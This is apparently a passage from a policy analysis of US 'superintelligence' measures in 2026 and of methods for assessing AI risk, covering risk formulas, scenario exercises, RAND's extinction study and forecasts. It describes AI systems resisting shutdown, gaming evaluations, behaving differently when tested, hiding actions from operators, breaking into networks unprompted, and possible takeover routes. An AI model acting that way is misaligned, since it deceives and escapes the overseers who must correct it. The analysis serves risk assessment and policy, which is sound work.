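On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The order covers websites, reports and policy papers but does not change existing laws (Free Press Journal, *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The Pentagon's committee therefore keeps "Artificial Intelligence" in its legal name, though under the order, officials would write "SI" in the committee's report.

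Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order also gave the President's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. That period ended on November 28. A week later, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still wrote "AI" and that the new term was still causing confusion. Outside government, the term usually keeps its older meaning.

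Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Its leader is Jay Clayton, who now holds Tulsi Gabbard's former post as Director of National Intelligence. The other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the Vice President, the Defense and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as members.

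The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do about them. Clayton also intends the Force to prevent rules that would stifle innovation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the 120 days began on October 15, when the Force adopted its charter. The deadline is therefore February 12, 2027, less than two weeks after the Pentagon committee's report is due.

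At that first meeting, the Force decided to commission the President's science advisers to study AI risk. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". Members discussed no new laws or rules. The leaders had already warned "all SI companies" that week against reporting problems late, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards).

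Nearly all of this concerns current AI. The "SI companies" are today's AI companies, and people can already report jailbreaks and study AI-assisted hacking. "Model control" is the exception, since it could cover anything from a faulty office agent to a system that nobody can shut down. But the Force has treated control as a matter of reporting and accountability, and Stan describes no work on how far off superintelligence is or what a rival state might do with it. Although the Force's name refers to superintelligence, its program is so far much closer to that of the Section 1533 team.

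Similarly, the voluntary "White House Accord on Superintelligence", which Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed on the day of the order, covers models that companies are training and selling now. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) lists four kinds of safeguard: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, outside auditors, and a board committee to receive their reports. The controls are partly meant to stop models from breaking into computer systems they were not meant to enter. The accord also covers systems that try to preserve themselves without permission, so companies have promised to look for at least one sign of active loss of control. No court can enforce the accord, though Trump calls it "morally binding".

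### What has Trump said about the danger?

Three weeks before he announced the Force, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that he told foreign leaders on November 19 that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added, "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

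These remarks can be reconciled because Trump dismissed human extinction, the danger people usually associate with superintelligence, while the Force deals mainly with hacking, weapons and misbehaving products. A president could consistently think that extinction is an imaginary danger and that the others are real. Klippenstein's reading of the intelligence agencies, that they see AI as magnifying existing threats, would fit this position well. Trump's opposition to robust regulation also fits the Force's work so far, since it collects reports from companies and has proposed no rules.

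His latest comment is harder to classify. Giella reports that on December 4 Trump defended the new name by saying that the technology is "not artificial, it's super", then added that it "might be too super" at times and called for a little care. He may have meant that AI could become too powerful to control, or he may have been playing with the word. The comment is too slight to count as a change of policy, and an analyst who quoted it as a presidential warning about superintelligence would have to explain that Trump was by then using the term for all AI.

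### One office or two?

Separate offices keep urgent problems from displacing work on distant ones. Basumallik and colleagues think the Pentagon might neglect planning for AGI without the committee. The Super Intelligence Force spent much of its first two weeks on an incident and a reporting system, which shows how easily that can happen. The work also requires different people, since testing a model takes engineers who have access to it, while forecasting AGI takes people who can judge incomplete evidence about technology that may not arrive for years and who don't have to drop the subject whenever a current model causes a problem.

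The main drawback is that each office may not know what the other knows. Tests of current models are some of the best evidence about how close AGI is, but the act does not require the Section 1533 team to send its results to the committee. The schedule makes this worse, because the committee has to report before the team's framework is due. Some officials could pass information between the two groups, but this relies on a few very busy people noticing what matters. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer heads the team and sits on the committee. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, sits on the committee and has a representative on the team. He is also a vice chair of the Force.

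A system can also be one that no office has to examine. Suppose 40 Pentagon researchers testing an experimental agent find that it has hidden some of its actions from them. The agent is not a "major" system, so the team does not have to assess it. The committee writes policy and forecasts but has no duty to investigate, and Michael's reporting system is for AI companies. Yet the government might learn more about future loss of control from this agent than from any system the law requires it to examine. Drafts of the 2027 defense act include incident reporting inside the Pentagon, which would help if the final version covers experimental systems and also requires the reports to go to the committee.

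A single office would avoid the handover and could follow one model from a minor fault to a serious loss of control without any dispute over responsibility. The Force is the closest U.S. equivalent, and its membership gives it far more political influence than the Pentagon committee. But it would need to assign someone to the long-term question, which its present list of topics does not do. Two offices required to share their test results would probably serve the government better than one, and Congress could add that requirement in a sentence.

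## What questions separate one risk from the other?

An analyst can sort a claim about AI danger by asking who would act, what ability the harm requires, whether any system has shown that ability, when the harm could occur and whether anyone could reverse it. The answers do not depend on whether the writer says "generative AI", "AGI" or "superintelligence". They also help with cases that are hard to classify, such as an experimental agent that hides its actions and that no Pentagon office is required to examine.

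These tests adapt a list in *Converging Risks*, for which the Federation of American Scientists consulted more than 300 people at workshops. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on superintelligence, funded the project, though the Federation gives skeptics a fair hearing. It suggests putting five questions to any policy proposal:

1. Who or what acts: people, people working with AI, or the AI system itself?
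2. What arguments, evidence and historical comparisons does the proposal rest on?
3. Which risk or opportunity is it mainly about?
4. What evidence would count for or against that risk?
5. Will the evidence come early enough to change course, and could anyone gather it faster?

A threat analyst usually has to judge a claim about harm, so the questions need some adjustment. The question about the actor stays the same. The analyst can make the questions about evidence more specific by working out what ability the harm requires and then looking for a system that has shown it. The concern about timing becomes a question about dates. The test of reversibility comes from another part of *Converging Risks*, where the Federation classifies harms partly by how easily people can remedy them.

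### Who would act?

The Federation groups opinion about AI into three views, which differ most deeply over who can act.

People who hold the "mirage" view consider AI overhyped and expect its limits to last. In their account, the only actors are human: companies that promote AI, investors who fund it, and officials who buy it before it works. They usually compare AI to cryptocurrency and to its own past, when excitement repeatedly led to disappointment and funding cuts. The main dangers they see are fraud, wasted money, and governments that neglect ordinary harms while planning for fantastic ones. This view has become a poor account of what AI can do, because the leading systems of late 2026 beat specialists in some fields, but it still accurately describes many individual products.

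In the "normal technology" view, AI is powerful, but the actors are the people and organizations that use it, such as companies, armies or criminal gangs that reorganize their work around it. Supporters compare AI with steam and electricity. Electric power took decades to raise productivity because owners first had to redesign their factories, and AI may spread just as slowly. The dangers include systems that fail outside testing conditions, operators who trust them too much, and unskilled people who gain abilities that once required expertise.

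In the "autonomous power" view, the AI system may itself become an actor. Supporters think very steep change is possible within years, especially if there is an intelligence explosion. Like Rendall and colleagues, they worry that such a system would gather resources and avoid shutdown. They compare AI with biological evolution and pandemics, though the Federation concedes that these comparisons are imperfect.

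In a companion briefing book, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes how people with each view would read the same warnings about AI and hacking. Those who see hype would call the warnings overrated. Those who see a normal technology would expect to manage the problem as defensive systems spread over the next couple of decades. Those who expect superintelligence might want revolutionary regulation, because autonomous systems could soon carry out sophisticated attacks beyond human control. So an analyst who has already decided whether AI can act on its own has settled much of the argument before looking at any evidence.

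The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named the middle position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word does not mean unimportant. They explain in a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but it would not have conveyed their opposition to treating AI as an exception.

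Narayanan and Kapoor think we should measure power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, rather than "intelligence." Modern people are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but have far more power because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they would compare a future AI system with a person who also has AI. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

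Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely. For that to end in catastrophe, a capable system has to gain great power and then use it against human interests. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep power from such a system, so they concentrate on alignment, which means making its aims match what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead limit the system's power, and they recommend audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege", the security rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires.

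They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Either prediction could count against them if it proved wrong, and an intelligence agency could test the one about forecasting fairly easily with its own analysts.

Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave military AI out of their essay because they think it needs a deeper analysis. This is a large gap for security analysts, who can use the essay's argument about criminals and terrorists but cannot cite it to show that military AI is safe.

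Forecasters in the autonomous-power camp answered Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They dispute, among other things, that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits and that people can control it safely without alignment. The argument about slow spread is probably weaker for security than for economics. A hospital may take years to approve a new AI system, but a gang attacking the hospital needs no approval, and neither does an agent that has escaped its operators. Narayanan and Kapoor complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how hostile actors use AI, so nobody can say with much confidence how quickly criminals are adopting it.

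### What ability does the harm require, and has any system shown it?

Some harms that sound futuristic require only ordinary AI capabilities, not superintelligence, so they belong under present-day risks. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an attacker who uses AI to search social media for personal details, choose employees to target, write each of them a convincing email and exploit the passwords they give away. A model that writes the email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, because only the attacker knows how the steps fit together. They conclude that the main defenses must be outside the model, in email filters, safer browsers and staff training.

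Test results do not reliably show whether a system has the necessary ability. The Federation points out that high scores on virology questions do not prove that a model can help someone carry out harmful laboratory work. A low score can also mislead if the danger appears only when the model has tools or a determined user.

The Federation also stresses the gap between doing something once and doing it reliably. How much this gap protects people depends on the type of harm. A criminal who sends a thousand fraudulent emails can succeed even if 990 of them fail. One serious mistake may be enough to stop a terrorist who is growing a dangerous virus, or an AI system that is trying to hide from its operators for months. Unreliable AI can therefore already be useful to fraudsters and still be nearly useless for more ambitious crimes.

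To assess a claim that an AI system itself would act, analysts need to know how researchers produced the evidence. In controlled demonstrations, models with broad goals have manipulated the tests meant to evaluate them or resisted shutdown. Critics reply that many of these experiments use artificial settings and explicit instructions that encourage such behavior. These demonstrations show that a model can behave this way under those conditions, not that it would do so unprompted in ordinary use.

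No one can demonstrate what a superintelligence would do, because none exists. Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned AI "speculative", meaning that it is unknown whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was always either zero or 100 percent, and further observations settled which it was. A 10 percent chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because it mostly reflects events that have not happened yet, and more observation would not remove the uncertainty. Research on misalignment might also show that the risk is not zero, so calling it speculative is a reason to do the research and does not mean that the risk is small.

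Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the risk mainly because organizations test technology before they trust it. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally and ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone gave it important work. This argument is a good answer to fears about a clumsy machine, but it works less well against a system that recognizes a test and behaves itself until the test is over. The Federation reports growing evidence that models change their behavior during evaluation. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but consider it an engineering problem, since developers can inspect a model's internal workings and use other AI to catch it. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether methods for detecting deception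 will improve as quickly as models' ability to deceive.

### When could it happen, and could anyone reverse it?

The Federation classifies harms by their size, how they unfold over time and how deeply they reach into political, economic and social systems, which affects how easily people can repair the damage. An analyst therefore needs to ask when a harm could begin and how long it would last. Ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, could hit a hospital tomorrow and disrupt it for weeks. A takeover by superintelligence might be many years away or never happen, but it could be permanent.

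Loss of control does not always have a clear date. The Federation distinguishes a "fast takeoff", in which an intelligence explosion produces systems that nobody can control, from "gradual disempowerment", in which people hand over decisions piece by piece to systems they understand less and less. Gradual disempowerment is particularly hard to fit into an annual threat assessment. If each year's change is small, analysts could truthfully report every year that they expect no loss of control within twelve months and still miss it.

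The closest real-world comparisons for a fast loss of control are things that copy themselves. NotPetya, malware that spread automatically far beyond its original target, caused more than $10 billion of damage by one estimate. The COVID-19 pandemic cost the world economy more than $10 trillion. The Federation uses both to give a sense of scale, but notes that neither was an intelligent adversary.

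Whether harm can be reversed also depends on what people have connected to the AI. Analysts can correct a false warning in a database, but they cannot recall a missile fired because of it. Leaders may also refuse to back down after a mistaken strike for fear of looking weak. Because a small technical fault can have permanent consequences without any superintelligence, it makes sense to ask how capable the AI is separately from whether the harm can be reversed.

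The two risks may also differ in when evidence arrives. Each year of ransomware attacks gives analysts new data and a chance to adjust. With a fast takeoff, conclusive evidence might arrive too late to use, so some analysts rely on thought experiments and extrapolation. That is a reason to use these methods, but any particular extrapolation could still be wrong.

### Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

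Security agencies often combine such judgments in a formula that the Federation also uses:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers the actors who might cause harm, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that would let them succeed, and consequence means the resulting damage. The three are multiplied because reducing any one of them reduces the risk. Polio vaccination, for instance, made far fewer people vulnerable to the virus, even though the virus still exists.

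To get a number, an analyst can use attempts per year for the threat and the cost of each successful attack for the consequence. For vulnerability, the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) uses a conditional probability, the chance that protective systems fail. The following figures for ransomware attacks on a group of hospitals are invented:

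| | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Cost per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 40 | 5% | $10 million | $20 million |
| With AI | 80 | 8% | $10 million | $64 million |

In this example, AI's uplift, measured in money, is the $44 million a year it adds to the expected loss. The extra attempts alone would have raised the loss to $40 million, and the higher success rate alone would have raised it to $32 million. If the hospitals cannot stop the extra attempts, they would have to cut the attackers' success rate to 2.5 percent to bring the loss back to $20 million.

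Real estimates are harder to make, but they give analysts specific numbers to argue about. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a workshop on ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized businesses. The model started with 200 attackers. Some experts said AI could not remove the hardest barrier to entry, which was becoming an affiliate of an established gang. One gang, LockBit, asked affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old, freely available code, though some participants doubted that victims would take an unknown gang's threats seriously. The argument for more attempts per attacker was simpler, since AI lets each attacker automate a great deal. Analysts could test these views against records of later attacks.

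Now suppose a superintelligent system could cause $10 trillion of damage, roughly the cost of COVID-19, with a probability between 0.01 and 10 percent. These figures are also invented. The expected loss is then between $1 billion and $1 trillion, a thousandfold range, and the formula can't be used to narrow it.

Whether superintelligence is the greater risk depends on its probability, and the 0.01 percent that gives an expected loss of $1 billion has no more evidence behind it than the 10 percent. If the probability were below 0.00064 percent, the hospitals' expected loss of $64 million would be larger, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the true probability could be zero. The comparison also mixes a yearly loss with a probability that has no stated period. The $10 trillion is no more certain, since the Federation warns that a rogue AI might do vastly more damage than the pandemic did.

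The sum also fails as an estimate for more basic reasons, including the lack of any record of attempts. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a well-grounded probability can come from many similar past events, as in car insurance, or from an exact model, as in poker. Forecasters have neither for superintelligence, so they rely on personal judgment, and their answers depend heavily on what they assume about the technology. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert attributed 67 percent of all global catastrophic risk to AI if AI progresses rapidly, but only about 30 percent if it progresses slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should not base AI policy on such sums, though analysts have other ways to reason about unknown probabilities.

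Intent is also undefined. The Federation treats threat as intent multiplied by capability, which suits a gang better than an AI system with no known plans. An analyst who sets the system's intent at zero will calculate zero risk however capable it is, while one who believes that any very capable system would seek power will calculate an enormous risk. Both results mostly reflect what the analyst already believed.

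The most serious difficulty is that weak oversight appears on both sides of the multiplication sign. With ransomware, the gang exists whether or not the hospital has good passwords. With a powerful AI system, the Federation argues, poor oversight could create the attacker:

- In training, developers reward something they can measure, such as approval from evaluators, and the system may learn to seek approval at the expense of accuracy.
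- In testing, a system that knows it is under observation may learn which faults its overseers miss.
- In use, the system may receive passwords, tools and access to important networks, which put it in much the same position as a disloyal employee.

The same weaknesses that let a system turn against its operators would also help it succeed. Suppose one developer has weak oversight. There is a 20 percent chance that its system will turn against its operators (the threat) and, if it does, a 20 percent chance that it will get past the safeguards (the vulnerability). A second developer has excellent oversight, and both chances are zero. An analyst who averages across the developers gets 10 percent for threat and 10 percent for vulnerability, and multiplies them to get a risk of 1 percent. The correct average is 2 percent, because the first developer's risk is 4 percent and the second's is zero.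 The analyst missed half the risk by treating threat and vulnerability as independent.

### Cox's criticism of the formula

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox identified this problem with correlated factors well before anyone applied the formula to superintelligence. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (Cox, 2008), he criticized methods then in use for deciding which American infrastructure to protect. He also argued that the formula produces risks that analysts cannot simply add together, and that it does not show how to divide a limited budget among defenses. He found the numbers for threat, vulnerability and consequence inherently subjective and ambiguous.

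Cox's other main objection is that terrorists adapt. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example. An attacker can strike one port with plan A, which has a 30 percent chance of success, or another with plan B, which has a 60 percent chance. A successful attack on an undefended port would kill a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both partly, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000. Plan B looks better for the attacker, so the obvious choice is to defend its target heavily.

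But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B will work. There is a 60 percent chance that it will, in which case he uses it. Otherwise he switches to plan A. Defending only against plan B now saves 540,000 lives on average, while dividing the defenses saves 576,000. The defender's original figures were correct, but the probability of each attack depended on what the attacker would learn later. Brown and Cox also imagine an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of likely attacks and picks one from the middle, which makes the ranking wrong. An AI system that can detect when it is being tested would pose a similar problem, because its behavior would depend partly on its information about the people assessing it.

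Barry Ezell defended the formula, arguing that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know and that toy examples do not prove that other methods would work on real problems. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) replied that analysts cannot consider information they do not have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. The reply is logically correct, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula leads to bad decisions in practice.

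In 2010, the National Research Council found the formula generally suitable for breaking a risk into parts and organizing information. But it judged that none of the department's methods outside natural disasters were good enough yet to support decisions, because nobody had tested their validity and reliability. The Federation likewise calls the formula a heuristic and warns against taking it literally. For superintelligence, that means using threat, vulnerability and consequence to organize an argument, without multiplying them together.

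### Three hard cases

The five tests are most useful when a claim does not clearly belong to either present misuse or superintelligence.

| Test | AI-designed pathogen | A state far ahead in AI | An agent that breaks into systems unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | A person or state using AI | A government using AI, or rivals that fear it | The AI system, during a task that people gave it |
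| What ability does it require? | Expert biological design, plus laboratory skill and materials | For a crisis, only the belief that a decisive lead is near; for lasting dominance, probably something close to superintelligence | Competent hacking |
| Has any system shown it? | In part | Not the ability to dominate | Yes |
| When? | Some help with planning now; a complete weapon is harder to date | A crisis could come now; dominance has no reliable date | Now |
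| Can anyone reverse it? | Not once a contagious disease has spread widely | Perhaps, if rivals can catch up | Usually, if the operators notice and can still stop it |

An AI-designed pathogen is a case of misuse if a person asks for the design and releases the result. The possible death toll is no reason to group it with superintelligence, because the size of a disaster does not show who caused it or how capable the tools were. The Federation considers laboratory work, practical know-how and access to materials significant barriers, even as AI lowers the information barrier. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than it is an internet risk, since controls on dangerous materials and equipment work whether or not the terrorist used AI. That is sensible advice about where to put defenses, but it leaves open how many more people might now attempt an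 attack. The case would stop being misuse only if an AI system pursued the pathogen against its operators' wishes.

A state far ahead in AI presents two risks that could arise at different times. One is the crisis that Kreps fears, which could come before superintelligence exists. The Federation adds that much depends on how long leaders expect a lead to last. If they expect progress to be gradual and easy to copy, they will probably respond with familiar measures such as export controls and espionage. If they think a rival is about to gain a permanent lead, they may weaken their own safety rules or turn to sabotage. Analysts can assess those beliefs today from speeches, budgets and military plans. The other risk, that the leading state could actually dominate the rest, depends on future technology, and even that would not be loss of control if the AI obeyed its government.

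The agent that breaks into systems unprompted fits neither of the usual categories. Suppose a company asks an agent to find missing data, and the agent breaks into a supplier's network to get it. Nobody intended the crime, so it is not misuse. The agent does not have to be superintelligent either, and Anthropic disclosed real break-ins by its models in 2026. If the company can stop the agent at once, it has not lost control in the full sense, unlike the operators of the self-copying server agent.

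Supporters of the normal-technology view would probably call the break-in an accident and blame the company for giving the agent too much access, while supporters of the autonomous-power view would see an early example of a system choosing harmful means to reach its goal. Both could agree on restricting the agent's access, and later evidence could help show which view was closer to the truth. If better instructions and tighter permissions stopped such break-ins, the accident explanation would gain support. If agents kept finding ways around the restrictions, or began to conceal their actions, analysts would have good reason to treat the AI system itself as a threat.

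## How do analysts assess a system that does not exist yet?

Superintelligence has no track record to study, so analysts imagine several futures in which it might exist, work backwards from a hypothetical disaster to its possible causes, ask experts when it might arrive, or watch for signs that it is getting closer. Analysts use these methods to answer different questions, and people can easily mistake a vivid scenario for a forecast.

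### Scenarios: what if it happened?

In a scenario exercise, people describe a possible future and ask what a government would need to do about it, without first settling how likely it is. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives tried this in Ottawa on March 26, 2025. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota wrote up the results in *AI National Security Scenarios*. The method had four steps:

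1. The organizers chose three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many companies or countries share the lead.
2. They gave each uncertainty a few possible values for 2030. Five speeds, two levels of control and three numbers of leaders make 30 combinations.
3. They picked five scenarios that raised neglected security problems and wrote a short story about each.
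4. Groups of participants listed the dangers in each story and what governments could do about them.

| Scenario for 2030 | Main assumptions | Main dangers | Cass-Beggs and da Mota on likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | AI is little better than in 2026 but more reliable, and nearly everyone has it | Misuse by criminals and terrorists | "highly unrealistic given recent trends" |
| Precarious Precipice | AI beats people at many computer tasks but falls short of AGI | Accidents in critical systems, arms races, people gradually losing influence over decisions | No estimate |
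| Hypercompetition | Rival companies or states each control a superintelligence | A fast and catastrophic war | Human control is "unlikely to hold" |
| Hyperpower | One company or state controls the only superintelligence | Permanent tyranny | The same doubt about control |
| Rogue ASI | Nobody can control one or more superintelligences | Human extinction or disempowerment | No estimate |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota do not assign probabilities, but they argue that even a hypothetical 5 percent chance of AGI or superintelligence arriving within five years would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plan. They doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence built by 2030, so they presumably think the rogue scenario is the most likely of the three if superintelligence arrives by then.

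Three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence because the organizers chose extreme cases that governments tend to neglect, so the number does not indicate that superintelligence is probable. The organizers also left out futures in which AI reaches human level and stays there. They reasoned that anyone with one AGI could run many fast copies of it, which would soon lead to superintelligence. Many people dispute this forecast.

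An exercise like this cannot test its own assumptions. The rogue scenario assumes that the AI's goals conflict with human interests and that, once it can outthink humanity, it is probably too late to stop it. Participants could discuss what to do in that world, but they could not find out whether the real world would resemble it. Their loyalties also affected the results. The group that imagined an American company or government with the only superintelligence debated its benefits as well as the risk of nuclear war. The group that imagined China with the same technology identified no benefits, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen".

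The exercise was most useful for sorting policies. Cass-Beggs and da Mota use the term "no regrets" actions for policies that would help in most of the scenarios, such as stronger computer security, incident reporting and offline archives. "Necessary bets", such as a means of shutting down a superintelligence, matter mainly in one or two. Governments would normally carry out the first kind and keep the second in reserve, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend starting on both now, because AI might advance too quickly for a government to catch up and because they consider the cost relatively modest. Their argument is easy to accept for an archive but much harder to accept for a global system able to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. A government asked to pay for such a system would want the probabilities that the exercise leaves out.

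### Working backwards from extinction

RAND first assessed AI alongside other global disasters in the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (RAND, 2024), which it prepared to help the Federal Emergency Management Agency respond to a law on catastrophic risk. The assessment covered AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It found that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade.

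The following year, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which addresses a narrower question. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. This meant they did not have to guess at a machine's intent, one of the difficulties with the usual risk formula.

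One group of analysts started from the outcome, human extinction, which they defined as the death of every human being because a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. They then took three possible means of extinction, worked out how much of each it would take to kill everyone, and listed what an AI would have to be able to do.

The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries together have a little over 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched them all at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

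A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. One that killed 99.9999 percent would leave about 8,000, which might still be enough for humanity to survive. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore have to find and kill isolated communities after the pandemic. The team could not say whether this was likely, but did not rule it out.

**Geoengineering** means deliberately altering the climate. Carbon dioxide would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, but some industrial gases trap far more heat and last for centuries. A few hundred megatons of these gases would be enough, less than the world's annual output of plastic. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's verdict that geoengineering is "a true extinction threat" and might disprove the hypothesis, though the team added that it was unclear how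 AI would be instrumental.

Vermeer's team concluded that in each case an AI would fail unless it had the aim of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. The last requirement is a serious obstacle at present, because a pandemic that killed most people would also stop the power plants and data centers that AI depends on. The team acknowledged that an attacker might combine methods, for instance by using nuclear weapons against the survivors of a pandemic.

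The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to reduce the risk of human extinction, objects to the whole approach. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), it argues that RAND tried to predict how something vastly smarter than its researchers would think and act. It adds that a superintelligence would have no reason to limit itself to three methods people have already thought of.

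This objection applies to some of RAND's findings more than others. Intelligence alone does not increase the number of warheads in the world or the farmland they can contaminate. An AI could have more warheads built, but that would take factories, materials and time. Intelligence matters much more for deceiving officials, hiding a chemical industry and inventing a fourth method, and RAND's judgments about these rest on what human adversaries can do. The study is good evidence about three particular weapons but rather weak evidence about superintelligence in general.

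The Observatory also argues that extinction is the wrong place to start, because conquerors rarely kill everyone. In 1940 the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and a country of 9 million surrendered. If an AI could take control with that little violence, it could cause extinction later by any means and at any speed. A commenter fairly replied that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question and that the critics had switched to a different one. Also, the Netherlands surrendered to an army already inside its borders, and an AI would need some comparable way to enforce its demands. But a defense ministry would want to know about a takeover that left most people alive, and a study of extinction cannot rule one out.

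### Forecasts: when might it arrive?

Neither method gives a date. To get one, researchers define an event clearly enough that people could later agree whether it had happened, ask a panel when they expect it, and report the median answer. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

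In November 2026, several well-known AI commentators gave much earlier dates. The newsletter article *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes people revising their timelines after a report from METR, an organization that measures AI abilities. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, sees a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Forbes Australia reported that he told an audience in Toronto there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to a Defense One headline in *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), superintelligence may arrive "as soon as next year".

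These statements are hard to compare. The panel gave a median, the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, while "as soon as next year" describes the earliest serious possibility. A forecaster could believe both, for example by giving superintelligence a 10 percent chance by the end of 2028 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. A journalist could then truthfully report either that the forecaster thinks it may come within about two years or that the forecaster expects it in two decades. Christiano's warning is about a different event, a takeover, which might not require an AI that is better than people at nearly everything.

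The panel's event was demanding in one respect, because AI lagging behind in a single occupation would delay it. The panel also set aside the possibility that the event will not happen this century. Giving that possibility real weight would move the overall median later than 2050.

Still, definitions do not explain the whole gap. Superintelligence is a higher standard than beating good professionals, yet Patel expects it about 20 years before the panel's median expert expects the lower standard to be met. Timing may explain some of the difference, because the panel answered in April and May, before the latest measurements. Selection may also contribute, because the Institute reported the median of a whole panel, while people who have just changed their minds are more likely to announce their views. Mowshowitz notes that there are still many skeptics. Asking the same panel again would show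 how much the new evidence changes the views of people who have not publicly changed their minds.

Forecasts of extinction are even less reliable because nothing comparable has ever happened, as *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out. Vermeer was also skeptical of these forecasts, which often put the probability between 0 and 10 percent by 2100. Policymakers will keep asking for them anyway, so it matters what the numbers mean.

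### What does one probability leave out?

Imagine a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides. One has a star and two are blank. How likely is a star on the next roll? This example comes from Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The title refers to "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI will cause an apocalypse. Andrew Lohn shows that the die has three reasonable answers:

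- **Belief**, the strength of the evidence for a star, is 1/6, because only one side certainly has one.
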